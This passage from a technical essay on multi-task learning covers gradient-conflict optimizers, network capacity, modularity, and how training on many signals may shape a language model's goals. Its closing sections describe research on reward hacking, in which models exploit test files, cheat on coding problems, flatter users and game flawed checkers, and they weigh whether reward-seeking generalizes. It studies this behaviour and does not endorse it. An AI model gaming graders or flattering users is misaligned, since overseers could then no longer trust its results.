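The developer chooses c. At c = 0 this is ordinary gradient descent on the average loss, and as c grows without limit, the update direction approaches MGDA's. Solving for d directly involves as many variables as the network has parameters, but an equivalent problem has only one weight per task. It minimizes g_w · g₀ + c|g₀||g_w| over weighted averages g_w of the gradients, and sets d = g₀ + c|g₀| g_w/|g_w|. In the example g₀ = (−0.5, 0.5), and for moderate c the best g_w is g₁. At c = 0.5 the update still makes the first signal worse, though less than the average gradient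 would. Both signals improve only if c is above about 0.71.

According to *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025), GradNorm balances the sizes of the tasks' gradients during training by adjusting the loss weights, and it has a setting that gives slower-learning tasks larger gradients. Nash-MTL is based on bargaining theory. It limits the length of the update direction d and picks the one that maximizes the product of the tasks' improvements, gᵢ · d. With two tasks, this is the direction of the sum of the gradients after each is scaled to length one.

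| Update rule | d | g₁ · d | g₂ · d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (−1, 1) | −1 | 3 |
| MGDA | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| PCGrad | (0.2, 1.4) | 0.2 | 1 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | (−0.15, 0.5) | −0.15 | 0.79 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.8 | (0.07, 0.5) | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| Sum of gradients scaled to length one | (0.11, 0.45) | 0.11 | 0.24 |

The update in the last row helps both signals even though their gradients still point in conflicting directions. For two gradients, making their sizes equal before adding them always helps both signals unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. In the two-task case, the harm in a plain sum therefore comes from unequal sizes as much as from conflict.

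### What Pareto stationarity guarantees

MGDA stops when the shortest weighted average has length zero, the condition the previous section called Pareto stationarity. At such a point, no direction improves every loss to first order. If the weighted gradients add up to zero, the weighted sum of the products gᵢ · v is also zero for any direction v, so the products cannot all be positive.

Many settings that are not Pareto optimal also meet this condition. For example, a local minimum of one loss meets it no matter how high the other losses are, because all the weight can go to that loss's gradient, which is zero.

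Stationarity also does not determine which compromise training reaches. For the earlier losses θ² and (θ − 1)², every θ from 0 to 1 is Pareto stationary. With small steps, MGDA stops at θ = 1 if it starts from θ = 2, with losses of 1 and 0, and at θ = 0 if it starts from θ = −1, with losses of 0 and 1. PCGrad ends at almost the same two points. Gradient descent on the average loss and CAGrad with c below 1 both reach θ = 1/2 from either side. Liu and colleagues proved more generally that, for such c and a small enough step size, CAGrad converges to a stationary point of the average loss. In their two-parameter test with five starting points, plain gradient descent with Adam got stuck twice, while MGDA and PCGrad always reached the Pareto-optimal set, but at different points.

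### The contest with weighted sums

Two papers from 2022 disputed that these algorithms help real networks. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, by Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, compared MGDA, PCGrad and several others with the simplest baseline, a sum in which every task has a weight of one. The team used the same pipeline for every method and tuned ordinary regularization, the techniques that limit overfitting. The tests covered pairs of overlapping digits, 40 attributes of celebrity photographs, street scenes, and sets of 10 and 50 simulated robot tasks. No specialized optimizer consistently beat the plain sum.

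The plain sum also ran much faster, since it needs only one gradient computation per step. PCGrad took about 35 times as long on the photographs. On the 50 robot tasks, a run with the plain sum took about 15 hours, while PCGrad and MGDA needed more than a week. Kurin and colleagues suspected that earlier robot experiments had favored PCGrad because the baseline lacked a standard normalization of rewards.

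They also offered an explanation based on overfitting. Without regularization, the plain sum quickly drove the training loss on each photograph attribute toward its minimum, so conflict was not preventing the network from fitting the tasks. The specialized optimizers delayed overfitting. MGDA can stop at every point where the plain sum can and at many others, and Nash-MTL has the same stopping points as MGDA. A network that stops training before the sum reaches its minimum fits the training data less closely, which can improve its performance on new data.

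Xin and colleagues varied the weights. They trained models to translate English into French and Chinese, with French making up between 10% and 90% of the sampled data, and traced the front that these mixtures reached. They then trained models with MGDA, GradNorm, PCGrad and two other methods, using the same batch size and number of steps and tuning the learning rate for each. Every specialized optimizer reached a point on the front of the weighted sums. In most runs, the weights these algorithms implicitly gave the two languages barely changed during training, so the algorithms behaved like fixed weighted sums.

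The results for the specialized optimizers were even less favorable on French and Romanian, which has far less data. A 30:70 mixture did best on both languages in testing, while these optimizers settled near equal weights and did noticeably worse. Xin and colleagues also simulated a search over only three learning rates. Shifting those three values changed the result six to seven times as much, measured by standard deviation, as repeating a run with a new random seed. Researchers who report only the variation between seeds can therefore mistake a better learning rate for a better algorithm.

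Finding good weights for many tasks takes a lot of computation because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. In *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023) searched with a population of 12 models, regularly replacing the worst with altered copies of the best. On images from six domains, such as photographs and sketches, a small network trained with the resulting weights averaged 48.0% accuracy, compared with 46.8% for equal weights and 42.8% for either PCGrad or CAGrad. Royer and colleagues point out that these optimizers were not designed for this setting, where each image belongs to one domain. On eight groups of photograph attributes, where every image has a label for every task, tuned weights scored 91.28% and CAGrad scored 91.27%.

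Defenders replied that the test problems had been too easy. In *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, Gama and Grassi (2025) added tasks and finer categories to the street scenes and also tested the methods on predicting 11 properties of small molecules. They scored each method by its average percentage change in performance relative to networks trained on one task each.

| Problem | Equal weights | Fixed weights copied from a specialized optimizer | Best specialized optimizer |
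|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping digits, two tasks | −9.0% | −3.3% | −2.1% |
| Street scenes, three tasks | −5.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Molecules, 11 tasks | −135.7% | −53.7% | −53.6% |

The reply succeeds against equal weights but does little to refute Xin and colleagues' claim about tuned ones. For the middle column, Gama and Grassi averaged the weights that a specialized optimizer had used over its run, ending with the last epochs, then trained again with those weights fixed. This kept nearly all of the optimizer's advantage. A specialized optimizer may thus be most useful for finding weights, although the copied weights were fragile. For the molecules, a set taken from a run with a different learning rate gave results ranging from about −50% to −95%. *AutoScale* (2025) uses the same idea to search for good fixed weights within a single training run.

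Hu and colleagues' theorem about compromises that no choice of weights produces is a different kind of reply. It also suggests why translation into two languages would not reveal the problem. With a single hidden unit, two tasks always meet the sign-flipping condition from the previous section, because they have only one inner product and flipping one sign can make it non-negative.

### Later work on language models

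The dispute continued after researchers applied these algorithms to large language models. In *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution*, Hoang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 1,630 examples, each translated into eight languages. Conflicts between languages were concentrated in particular layers, often the early and late ones. The researchers therefore applied MGDA, CAGrad and PCGrad separately to blocks of parameters, which also saved memory. For one model, memory use fell from 123 gigabytes per processor to 72, the same as plain fine-tuning.

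Average scores rose by 1.6 to 2.9 points over plain fine-tuning on the eight languages, and by 1.3 to 2.7 points on five languages absent from the fine-tuning data. The gains are consistent, but the main comparison is with an average over languages, not with tuned language weights, so it does not resolve the objection from Xin and colleagues. Regularization may also explain part of the gains. One model's reading-comprehension score on the eight languages fell from 59.1 to 53.1 with plain fine-tuning and to 57.2 with CAGrad. An algorithm that simply changed the original model less might also reduce the drop.

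The theoretical argument for working in blocks is weaker. Hoang and colleagues describe their stopping condition as stricter than Pareto stationarity, because the gradients must cancel within every block. But each block may use its own weights, which makes the condition easier to satisfy. Suppose two blocks have one parameter each, and the gradients are (1, 1) and (−1, −2). Equal weights cancel the first components, and weights of 2/3 and 1/3 cancel the second, so the block version of MGDA stops. Ordinary MGDA would continue in the direction (−3/13, 2/13), which lowers both losses.

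Other recent papers try different remedies for gradient conflict. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) applies PCGrad within separate modules during reinforcement learning, and *Minibatch Selection for Language Models via Partition Matroid Constrained Gradient Matching* (2026) reduces conflict by choosing different training examples. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) proposes its own rule for merging gradients, though it cites the 2022 criticism of such methods.

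### Does conflict predict harm?

Specialized optimizers may offer little, but very frequent gradient conflict could still be a useful warning sign. Royer and colleagues counted the pairs of tasks with conflicting gradients throughout training. Very high counts were associated with poor models, mostly early in training, but lower counts had little correlation with performance. Conflicts often became more common toward the end of training, while the loss was still falling. The one-parameter example follows the same pattern, since its gradients conflict only along the Pareto front.

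Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, distinguished fitting the training data from performance on new data. They varied the other tasks trained alongside a target task and found that more conflict went with worse optimization of the target but did not predict its accuracy on new data. In one experiment, they added more clothing images, with either correct or shuffled labels. The correctly labeled images raised accuracy on the original task, and the same images with shuffled labels lowered it. Both differences appeared within a few epochs, while training losses were still far above their final values, so conflict that halts training near the end cannot explain them.

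*Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) reports a much closer relationship, a correlation of 0.71 between gradient similarity and the benefit of joint training. This holds only when the tasks' training examples overlap by at least about 30%. Below that, differences between gradients mostly reflect differences between the data sets. A mathematics checker and a conversation judge usually score different prompts, so by this account the angle between their gradients would be weak evidence of whether they interfere.

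Gama and Grassi also found that equal weights did worst on problems where the tasks' gradients were least similar to their average. The average cosine was about 0.7 for their easier problems, 0.45 for the street scenes with three tasks and 0.3 for the molecules. However, K gradients of equal length at right angles to one another each have a cosine of 1/√K with their average, which is 0.71 for two tasks and 0.30 for eleven. Their measure may therefore have ranked the problems by the number of tasks.

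Correlations don't show whether removing conflict would help. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?*, tested this on a small transformer that both drew colored grids from descriptions and answered questions about them. In 63 training runs, the correlation between conflict a quarter of the way through and the final average score was −0.20, with a 95% interval from −0.46 to 0.08. They then removed an increasing share of the conflicting component from one gradient and left the rest of the setup unchanged. Conflict fell steadily, but the trade-off between the two tasks stayed about the same. PCGrad averaged 0.820 and CAGrad 0.818, compared with 0.814 for the plain method, while MGDA scored only 0.694. These results show that lower conflict need not bring a better compromise, even when both tasks share every parameter, but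 a toy model that trains on a laptop can't establish what happens in a large one.

### What the view predicts about goals

This view suggests two possible outcomes for a model's goals. One signal might have much larger gradients than the rest and so cause most of the changes to the shared parameters. The model might then come to pursue mainly what that signal rewards, even if the developer intended a different balance. Alternatively, the compromise between the signals might be unstable and depend on the initial parameters, the order of the data and when training stopped. Two models trained on the same mixture would then weigh the same values differently.

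The mathematics gives limited support to the first prediction. Once training on a weighted sum of two losses converges, the weighted gradients cancel, so they have the same length and neither dominates. Before that, a large gradient may only mean that the network has much left to learn. In Jiang and colleagues' plain runs, the drawing gradient ended up about one-fortieth as long as the question-answering gradient, but the model scored 0.998 on drawing and only 0.630 on question answering. MGDA, which favors short gradients, raised drawing to 1.000 and reduced question answering to 0.389. Dominance by the largest gradient is more plausible when training stops early or proceeds in stages, because in each stage only the current signals have a gradient.

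The second prediction follows directly for MGDA and PCGrad, because where they stop can depend on where they start. For a weighted sum, whether it follows depends on the shape of the losses. If there is a single minimum, the starting point doesn't affect the final result.

Both predictions also depend on an inference from a model's gradients to its goals, which the theory does not justify. Two signals can conflict because they reward incompatible answers to the same request, or because separate tasks, such as French and Chinese translation, use the same parameters in different ways. The inner product of the gradients is negative in both cases, but only the first involves competing outcomes. Training several models on the same mixture from different starting points and comparing their choices when values compete would test the prediction of instability more directly than measuring their gradients.

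## The view that a large network need not compromise

Tasks may also interfere with each other because they share a limited number of parameters, regardless of the angles between their gradients. On this view, a large enough network can learn each task as well as a separate network would, provided that its input indicates which task to perform.

The earlier one-parameter example shows the idea. One signal favored an output of 0 and another an output of 1, and the single parameter θ had to serve both. Suppose the input now includes a marker c, which is 0 for the first task and 1 for the second, and the network has a second parameter φ and outputs θ + φc. The losses become

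L₁ = θ² and L₂ = (θ + φ − 1)².

Both objectives are zero at θ = 0 and φ = 1. The Pareto front shrinks from a curve to the single point (0, 0), and minimizing a weighted sum of the objectives leads there for any positive weights.

### When the front shrinks to a point

Hu and colleagues, whose theorem about unreachable compromises concerns narrow layers, also cover wide ones. Their linear network multiplies an input vector x by a shared matrix W, which has one column for each of its q hidden units, and then by a task-specific vector aᵢ, so the prediction for task i is xᵀWaᵢ. Let βᵢ be the coefficients of the best linear prediction for task i. If q is at least k, the number of tasks, W can have each βᵢ as its i-th column, and aᵢ can select that column. Then Waᵢ = βᵢ for every task, and each loss is the lowest possible for a linear model.

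This solution dominates every setting with different losses, so the front has only one point. The choice of positive weights makes no difference, because any setting that misses one of the minima has a higher weighted sum. The network may need fewer than k units. If the best predictions for ten tasks are all combinations of the same three vectors, three hidden units are enough.

Hu and colleagues prove a similar result for a nonlinear network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative. For k tasks with n training examples each, nk hidden units are enough to reach zero training loss on every task. The proof gives each task its own block of n units and connects the task's output only to that block. For ten tasks with a million examples each, this construction uses ten million units. The network memorizes the examples, so the result doesn't guarantee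 good performance on new data, and the proof doesn't show that gradient descent would find such a solution. In practice, ordinary training can come close to zero training loss on every task, as it did when Kurin and colleagues minimized the plain sum of the task losses without regularization in their photograph experiments.

### Interference as competition for capacity

Below that width, tasks have to share hidden units, and how much this reduces performance depends on how similar the tasks are. For example, suppose two tasks share one hidden unit and their inputs vary equally in all directions. If the tasks' best coefficient vectors have length one and form an angle α of at most 90 degrees, the best balanced direction lies halfway between them and captures a share (1 + cos α)/2 of each task. This share is 75% at 60 degrees and 50% at 90 degrees. A second hidden unit raises it to 100% for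 both tasks.

Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, showed that training on a second task can hurt the first even when the two have similar solutions. In a simulation, two tasks had coefficient vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.96, but the inputs for the two tasks varied mostly in different directions. Adding the second task worsened predictions on the first unless the second had many examples. When the inputs varied in the same directions, the second task helped. *Phase Transitions in Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Perceptrons* (2021), a theoretical analysis of two related single-layer classifiers, finds that transfer switches sharply from harmful to helpful as the tasks become more similar.

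Extra width also has a drawback. Wu and colleagues prove that once the shared layer has as many units as there are tasks, an optimal joint solution reproduces the separate ones. No task then benefits from another's data, and a task with few examples overfits just as it would alone. They also trained a recurrent network on six text-classification tasks and varied the size of its shared layer from 5 to 500 units. It did best with 100, while the best separate networks had 1,205 units in total. The joint network averaged 85.1% accuracy, against 82.6% for the separate ones, but its accuracy at sorting questions by type was only 78.7%, against 85.7%. The narrow shared layer seems to have hurt performance on this task, although it helped on most of the others.

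In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?* (2019), Standley, Zamir and colleagues trained networks on every combination of five vision tasks, such as estimating depth and detecting edges. A network of about 4 million parameters trained on all five tasks had a total loss 19% worse than five single-task networks of that size, which together used five times as much computation. When the researchers shrank the single-task networks so that all five together used only as much computation as the joint network, the joint network's total loss was 0.3% better.

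They then repeated the experiment with a larger network of 16.5 million parameters. Training tasks in pairs improved performance by an average of 13.5% over half-size networks trained on one task each, whereas in the smaller network it had reduced performance by 1.2%. Five gains of 26% to 89% produce the whole average, so it supports the capacity account less strongly than it seems to. The other 15 results average slightly below zero, and the number of improvements rose only from 11 to 12 out of 20. Depth estimation and keypoint detection still made each other worse. How well a pair worked in the small network was almost unrelated to how well it worked in the large one, with a correlation of 0.08.

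Standley and colleagues therefore proposed task grouping, which divides the tasks among several networks so that tasks that help each other train together. In all four of their settings, the best grouping did better than either one joint network or five separate ones, even when there was enough computation for five full-size networks. For the smaller network size, the best selection included three networks that were each trained on three tasks but used to predict only one.

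*Boosting Multitask Learning on Graphs through Higher-Order Task Affinities* (2023) reports a more direct problem for the capacity account. The researchers paired one target task with the task that harmed it most, then widened the network. The harm persisted, which they attribute to differences between the tasks' data. The theorems concern training loss, so this result doesn't contradict them, but it shows that added width may not help on new data.

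### What happens as models grow

For translation from English into French and Chinese, Xin and colleagues made their model up to four times as deep, increasing it from 120 million to 187 million parameters. The deeper models' Pareto fronts lay strictly closer to zero loss on both languages, so these models were better for any weighting of the two. Enlarging the model was also a better use of computation than using a specialized optimizer. The largest model trained at 5.48 steps per second with a plain weighted sum, while the smallest trained at 4.81 with MGDA, which had brought no improvement over tuned weights.

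A larger model would probably translate better into either language alone, so a better front does not prove that the languages interfere less. Royer and colleagues tested for interference more directly by comparing joint and single-dataset models of the same size. Joint training tended to improve relative to separate training as size increased, and for photographs paired with sketches it went from worse to better. Most of the benefit appeared on test data rather than training data, so it reflects better generalization as well as any reduction in competition. The frequency of gradient conflicts hardly changed with size. If conflicts were the main cause of interference, they should have become rarer as joint training improved.

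The front did not shrink to a point in either experiment. Royer and colleagues found that the choice of weights still mattered in larger models, and that the ranking of different weights often stayed the same across sizes. The K2 Team forecast that the data mixture would still matter in a much larger model, though changing the mixture changes both the weights and the data the network sees.

### Conflicts that capacity cannot remove

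The proof for wide networks gives every task its own output. A language model has only one set of output probabilities for each prompt, so it can separate two tasks only if their prompts differ. In the example with the marker, suppose that a fraction m of each task's inputs arrive without it. The network has to give all of these the same answer, θ. Even if it handles every other input perfectly, its losses are

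L₁ = mθ² and L₂ = m(θ − 1)².

This is the original Pareto front multiplied by m, the fraction of inputs that are ambiguous. With equal weights, each loss is m/4, or 0.025 if one input in ten is ambiguous, and a larger network cannot lower both losses at once.

When m = 1, the two signals always favor different answers to the same prompt. The weights then matter again, and their effect depends on the kind of signal. Suppose the answer is yes or no, a signal with weight w favors yes, and a signal with weight 1 − w favors no. If both signals are demonstrations, the loss is −w log p − (1 − w) log(1 − p), where p is the probability of yes, and its minimum is at p = w. If both are rewards, the expected total is wp + (1 − w)(1 − p), which is linear in p, so the best value of p is 0 or 1 unless the weights are equal. With w = 0.6, demonstrations produce a model that answers yes 60% of the time, while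 rewards push it toward always answering yes.

Even when every prompt is clear, regularization can bring back a compromise. Weight decay, a common form, penalizes the squares of the parameters. In the example, minimizing L₁ + L₂ + ½(θ² + φ²) gives θ = 2/11 and φ = 6/11, so the network outputs 0.18 and 0.73 instead of 0 and 1. The penalty discourages the network from treating the two tasks differently, which can help when tasks have components in common.

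Limited training time has a similar effect. When training on L₁ + L₂ without the penalty starts from θ = φ = 0, the model already performs the first task perfectly. With small steps, however, θ rises to about 0.27 before returning to zero, because the second task initially changes the shared parameter as well as its own. If training stops before θ returns to zero, some error on the first task remains.

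### Separate modules and separate goals

If a large network can serve each signal fully in its own context, we would expect it to learn separate behaviors for different contexts. A model might be exact where a program checks its answers and agreeable where people rate them, with no pressure to merge the two into a single goal. Reinforcement learning could produce this separation if it made small changes to mostly different parameters for each domain. The view also contradicts the prediction of a fixed exchange rate between signals. When one solution is best for every signal, tripling the weight on safety does not change the losses that training reaches, so the weight can't be inferred from the model's performance.

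Simulated evolution offers some support for modular solutions. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) describes earlier experiments with logic circuits. In some runs, the target function switched every 20 generations between (x XOR y) AND (w XOR z) and (x XOR y) OR (w XOR z), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Under a fixed target, evolution typically produced compact circuits without separable parts. Under the switching targets, it typically produced two XOR modules and a third module that mutations rewired between AND and OR.

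Kashtan and colleagues explain this with a model in which a two-by-two matrix turns inputs into outputs, with a small penalty on the square of each entry. One target is to map the vector (1, 1) to itself, and the other is to map (1, −1) to itself. If the matrix's first row is (a, b), the first target requires a + b = 1, and the penalty is smallest at (½, ½). The second requires a − b = 1, and the penalty is smallest at (½, −½). Both solutions mix the two inputs, but only (1, 0) meets both targets, and it uses just one input. Switching between the targets very quickly amounts to maximizing a weighted average of the two fitness functions. Kashtan and colleagues found that this leads to the modular matrix for almost any division of time between the targets, much as a wide network reaches the same point under any positive weights.

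However, these modules correspond to the parts that the targets share, not to the targets themselves. Both versions of the circuit use both XOR modules, so the experiments are better evidence for reusable parts than for a separate behavior in each context. The populations also adapted through new mutations after every switch, whereas a language model has to handle all its contexts with the same parameters. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (2010) examines a closer parallel, in which one genotype must produce different patterns of gene activity under different conditions. In *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity in gene regulatory networks* (2018), selection for a second activity pattern raised average normalized modularity from −0.16 to 2.46, and the increase was greater in networks with fewer connections. But multiple targets do not always produce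 modularity. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) reports no increase under alternating targets for any combination of parameters in its main model, or in a variant where only half the genes counted toward the alternating target.

Johnston and Fusi report that artificial neural networks trained on context-dependent tasks develop modular representations (*Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*). Capacity alone does not guarantee modularity. In the linear network of Hu and colleagues, replacing W with WR and every aᵢ with R⁻¹aᵢ, for any invertible matrix R, leaves all the predictions unchanged, but hidden units that each served one task may now each serve several. A network can therefore achieve the best possible performance on every task whether its parts are separate or thoroughly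 mixed.

The theory leaves equally open whether a model learns separate habits or a unified goal, because a lack of pressure to merge behaviors doesn't create pressure to keep them apart. Either could again earn the same rewards in training, and the two could differ only on prompts that combine contexts, such as a distressed user's request to check a calculation. Researchers could train models of several sizes with different weights on the training signals and compare their answers to such prompts. If the signal weights stopped affecting performance in large models but still affected these answers, the view would be right about performance but wrong about the weights having no effect on behavior.

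## The view that training on many tasks favors what the tasks share

A network with spare capacity can often reach the same losses with shared or separate mechanisms, but training might still favor shared ones. Every task's gradient strengthens a component that all the tasks use, while a component used for only one task gets that reinforcement from a single gradient. On this view, more varied training makes a network rely more on general mechanisms, which could include a general goal.

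### Shared and specific parts in a toy model

The following model is only an illustration. There are N tasks, and the output on task i is s + lᵢ, where s is a parameter that all the tasks share and lᵢ is a local parameter that only task i uses. Every task has the same target, 1, so the average loss is

L = (1/N) Σᵢ ½(s + lᵢ − 1)².

All parameters start at zero, so the error e = 1 − s − lᵢ is the same on every task. A step of plain gradient descent with size η raises s by ηe but raises lᵢ by only ηe/N, because lᵢ appears in one of the N terms. So lᵢ equals s/N throughout training. When the error reaches zero, s = N/(N + 1) and lᵢ = 1/(N + 1). The shared part makes up half of the output when training with one task and 91% with ten tasks.

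Any other value of s, with lᵢ = 1 − s, would also give zero loss. All these solutions are Pareto optimal, and they differ only on new tasks. If an eleventh task starts with a local parameter of zero, a model trained on the first ten outputs 0.91, while a model that had learned only local parameters would output 0.

Disagreement between tasks shrinks the gradient on the shared parameter s. Suppose eight of the ten tasks have a target of 1 and two have a target of −1. The opposing tasks' gradients partly cancel, so the initial gradient on s is 0.6 of its size when all ten agree, while the gradient on each local parameter keeps its full size. Training ends with s = 0.55. If the tasks split five and five, their gradients on s cancel completely and s stays at its initial value.

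To vary the amount of agreement, let the outputs be vectors and let task i have a target tᵢ of length one, with the same cosine similarity c between every pair of targets. Each step changes s by the sum of the changes to the local parts, so s = l₁ + … + l_N. At the end of training lᵢ = tᵢ − s, which gives s = (t₁ + … + t_N)/(N + 1). The shared part then supplies this portion of each target:

s · tᵢ = (1 + (N − 1)c)/(N + 1).

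| Similarity c between targets | 1 task | 10 tasks | 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 75% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | 50% | 9% | 1% |

As the number of tasks grows, the portion approaches c. Adding tasks favors the shared part only if the similarity is above one half. If the tasks have less in common than that, adding more pushes the learned behavior into the local parts, which is the opposite of the view's prediction.

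How much of the output the shared part carries also depends on the optimizer. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the root mean square of its gradients. If every step uses all the tasks, this division cancels the factor of 1/N, and the shared part carries half the output however many tasks there are. If each step uses one task at random, lᵢ has a gradient of size e one time in N and zero otherwise. The average size is e/N and the root mean square is e/√N, so Adam moves lᵢ at roughly 1/√N of the speed of s. The shared part then carries about √N/(√N + 1) of the output, or 76% for ten tasks.

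### Common representations and skills

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar case about representations, the vectors that a network computes from its inputs. Its multitask scaling hypothesis is that fewer representations are good enough as the number of tasks grows, so networks that learn more tasks should end up more alike. This counting argument works best when every task constrains the same parameters. In the toy model, each new task brings its own local parameter, so s can still take any value.

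Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models. To compare two models, they took each photograph, listed the photographs that each model represented as most similar to it, and measured how much the two lists overlapped. Models that solved more tasks in a standard benchmark had representations more similar to each other. The overlap between language models and vision models also rose with language ability, but only to 0.16 out of a possible 1. They leave open whether that is a strong or a weak match.

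The comparison of vision models counted how many tasks each model could solve, not how many it was trained on, and the models also differed in design and data. It is therefore better evidence that capable models resemble each other than that training on more tasks causes the resemblance. In a result that comes closer to testing the hypothesis, CLIP models, which learn from images and text together, matched language models less well after fine-tuning on a single image-classification task.

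*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) proves that if the tasks together cover all the underlying variables in the data, a network that classifies optimally on every task must represent those variables separately. The result depends on how much of the data's structure the tasks cover, so a hundred near-copies of one task would not be enough.

Later tests have weakened the evidence for convergence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that common similarity measures give higher scores to larger networks even when their representations are unrelated. Wider networks have more dimensions in which chance correlations can occur, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers, from which researchers often report only the best match. Gröger and colleagues shuffled which inputs were paired to estimate the scores that chance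 alone would produce, then corrected for them. After the correction, the trend toward convergence largely disappeared on measures of overall structure. The representations in vision and language models still matched in which inputs were close neighbors, which is what Huh and colleagues had mainly measured, but not in the distances between them.

Even a high similarity score may not mean that two networks represent the same thing. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on covariance can't establish which of two things a representation stands for when the two tend to occur together, a difficulty known in the philosophy of mind as the disjunction problem. The same difficulty would affect a search for goals inside a model, because "the code is correct" and "the code passes the tests" are nearly always true together during training.

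For skills, the evidence is more direct. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 400 types of automatically generated problems at once. Its average score on six reasoning benchmarks rose by 3.37 percentage points, and adding more types of problems consistently improved general reasoning. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for models that operate a computer through its command line. Reducing the training domains from eight to four did not lower the overall success rate on about 300 held-out tasks, and performance did not fall significantly even in the omitted domains. The models had evidently learned skills that carry over to other domains, but including the four omitted domains in training added little.

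### Shared means and shared ends

Because representations and skills can serve many different goals, a network can share all of them across contexts and still pursue a different goal in each one. Suppose it chooses the action P(gᵢ), where gᵢ is the goal that context i activates and P is a planner that works out how to reach it. Every task trains P, but only task i trains gᵢ, so more tasks can improve the planner without making the goals more similar. The simulated circuits in the previous section had a comparable structure, with shared modules and a final step that changed with the target.

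This is the main objection to drawing conclusions about goals from shared mechanisms, and the toy model strengthens it. Signals from a mathematics checker and from human raters both train reading and reasoning, so c may be close to 1 for these skills, though it may be much lower for the outcomes the signals reward. With many such signals, the table would predict general skills alongside task-specific goals.

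The reply is that all the signals share one goal, which is reward. A model that works out what a grader rewards and provides it can use the same strategy for proofs, code and conversation. Training might favor this strategy because, as Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests, more circumstances reinforce a single goal that applies in all contexts.

### Toy scaling laws for reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, turns this reply into a mathematical model. It divides a language model's attempts at a task into two kinds. In reward-seeking attempts, the model reasons about how to get reward and acts on the result. In the others, it relies on local skills that suit the particular environment (a type of task with its own reward). If p is the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, a its average reward and b the average reward of the other attempts, the expected reward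 in one environment is

pa + (1 − p)b.

During training, a, b and p all change. Both a and b can reach the maximum, and each improves faster the more often the model makes the corresponding kind of attempt. Training raises p as long as a is greater than b. But p is tiny at first, so nearly all the attempts are of the other kind, and b may catch up with a before p has grown much. In a single environment, reward-seeking prevails if it starts with an advantage and the local skill improves slowly, or if reward-seeking improves fast enough to overtake the local skill.

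Additional environments matter because progress in one partly transfers to the others. If reward-seeking transfers well and local skills hardly at all, adding environments speeds up only reward-seeking. The post defines the critical diversity as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking prevails. This number rises as the initial p falls, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

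A simpler calculation, separate from the post's own, shows how such a law can arise. Suppose that reward-seeking has a constant advantage Δ until time T, when local skills catch up, and that all N environments train the same p. Gradient ascent on the log-odds of p then changes p at a rate of kNΔp²(1 − p)², where k is the learning speed. Starting from a small value p₀, p takes a time of about 1/(kNΔp₀) to become large. This is less than T only if

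N > 1/(kΔTp₀),

so a model that starts with one-tenth the probability of reward-seeking needs ten times as many environments.

The post also simulates environments that differ from each other, with less transfer between less similar ones. Reward-seeking still increases with diversity, provided that it has an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills. The result depends heavily on these two conditions. The post calls several of its other assumptions unrealistic, including that all attempts fall into two kinds and that improving a local skill never helps with reward-seeking.

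Commenters on the post questioned other parts of the model. One wanted it to account for how hard a skill is to learn. If reward-seeking makes separate skills unnecessary, it should come to dominate however rare it is at first, but if it still requires the skill specific to each environment, the extra reasoning may not be worth learning. The commenter also noted that generality doesn't define reward-seeking, since arithmetic generalizes well too. Another suggested that drives specific to a context might make the best strategies there easier to find. A third argued that the post conflates whether a model plans ahead with whether it treats the grading process as something it can influence.

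### What the reply assumes about transfer and exploration

Reward-seeking is a shared strategy only if reinforcing it in one setting makes it more likely in others. A model could instead learn to look for test files when it writes code and to agree with users when it chats. Both habits earn reward without involving a general idea of a grader. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found some transfer within programming: models that had learned to exploit their tests also cheated on other sets of coding problems, though less often on harder ones. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings, five of them outside coding, where models could score well by taking unintended actions. Reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raised the rate at which models did so. This evidence is broader, but a model can exploit a badly specified task without thinking about the grader.

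The reply also assumes that the model tries reward-seeking often enough for training to reinforce it. In the calculation above, the growth rate depends on p², so a strategy that the model never tries can't become more likely. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many variations of reinforcement learning in which models learned to exploit a flawed code checker very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers prompted them to look for exploits. Another post, *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, supports the same point with a theoretical model whose learned solution can depend on which strategies it happens to try first.

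### Reward-seeking in real training runs

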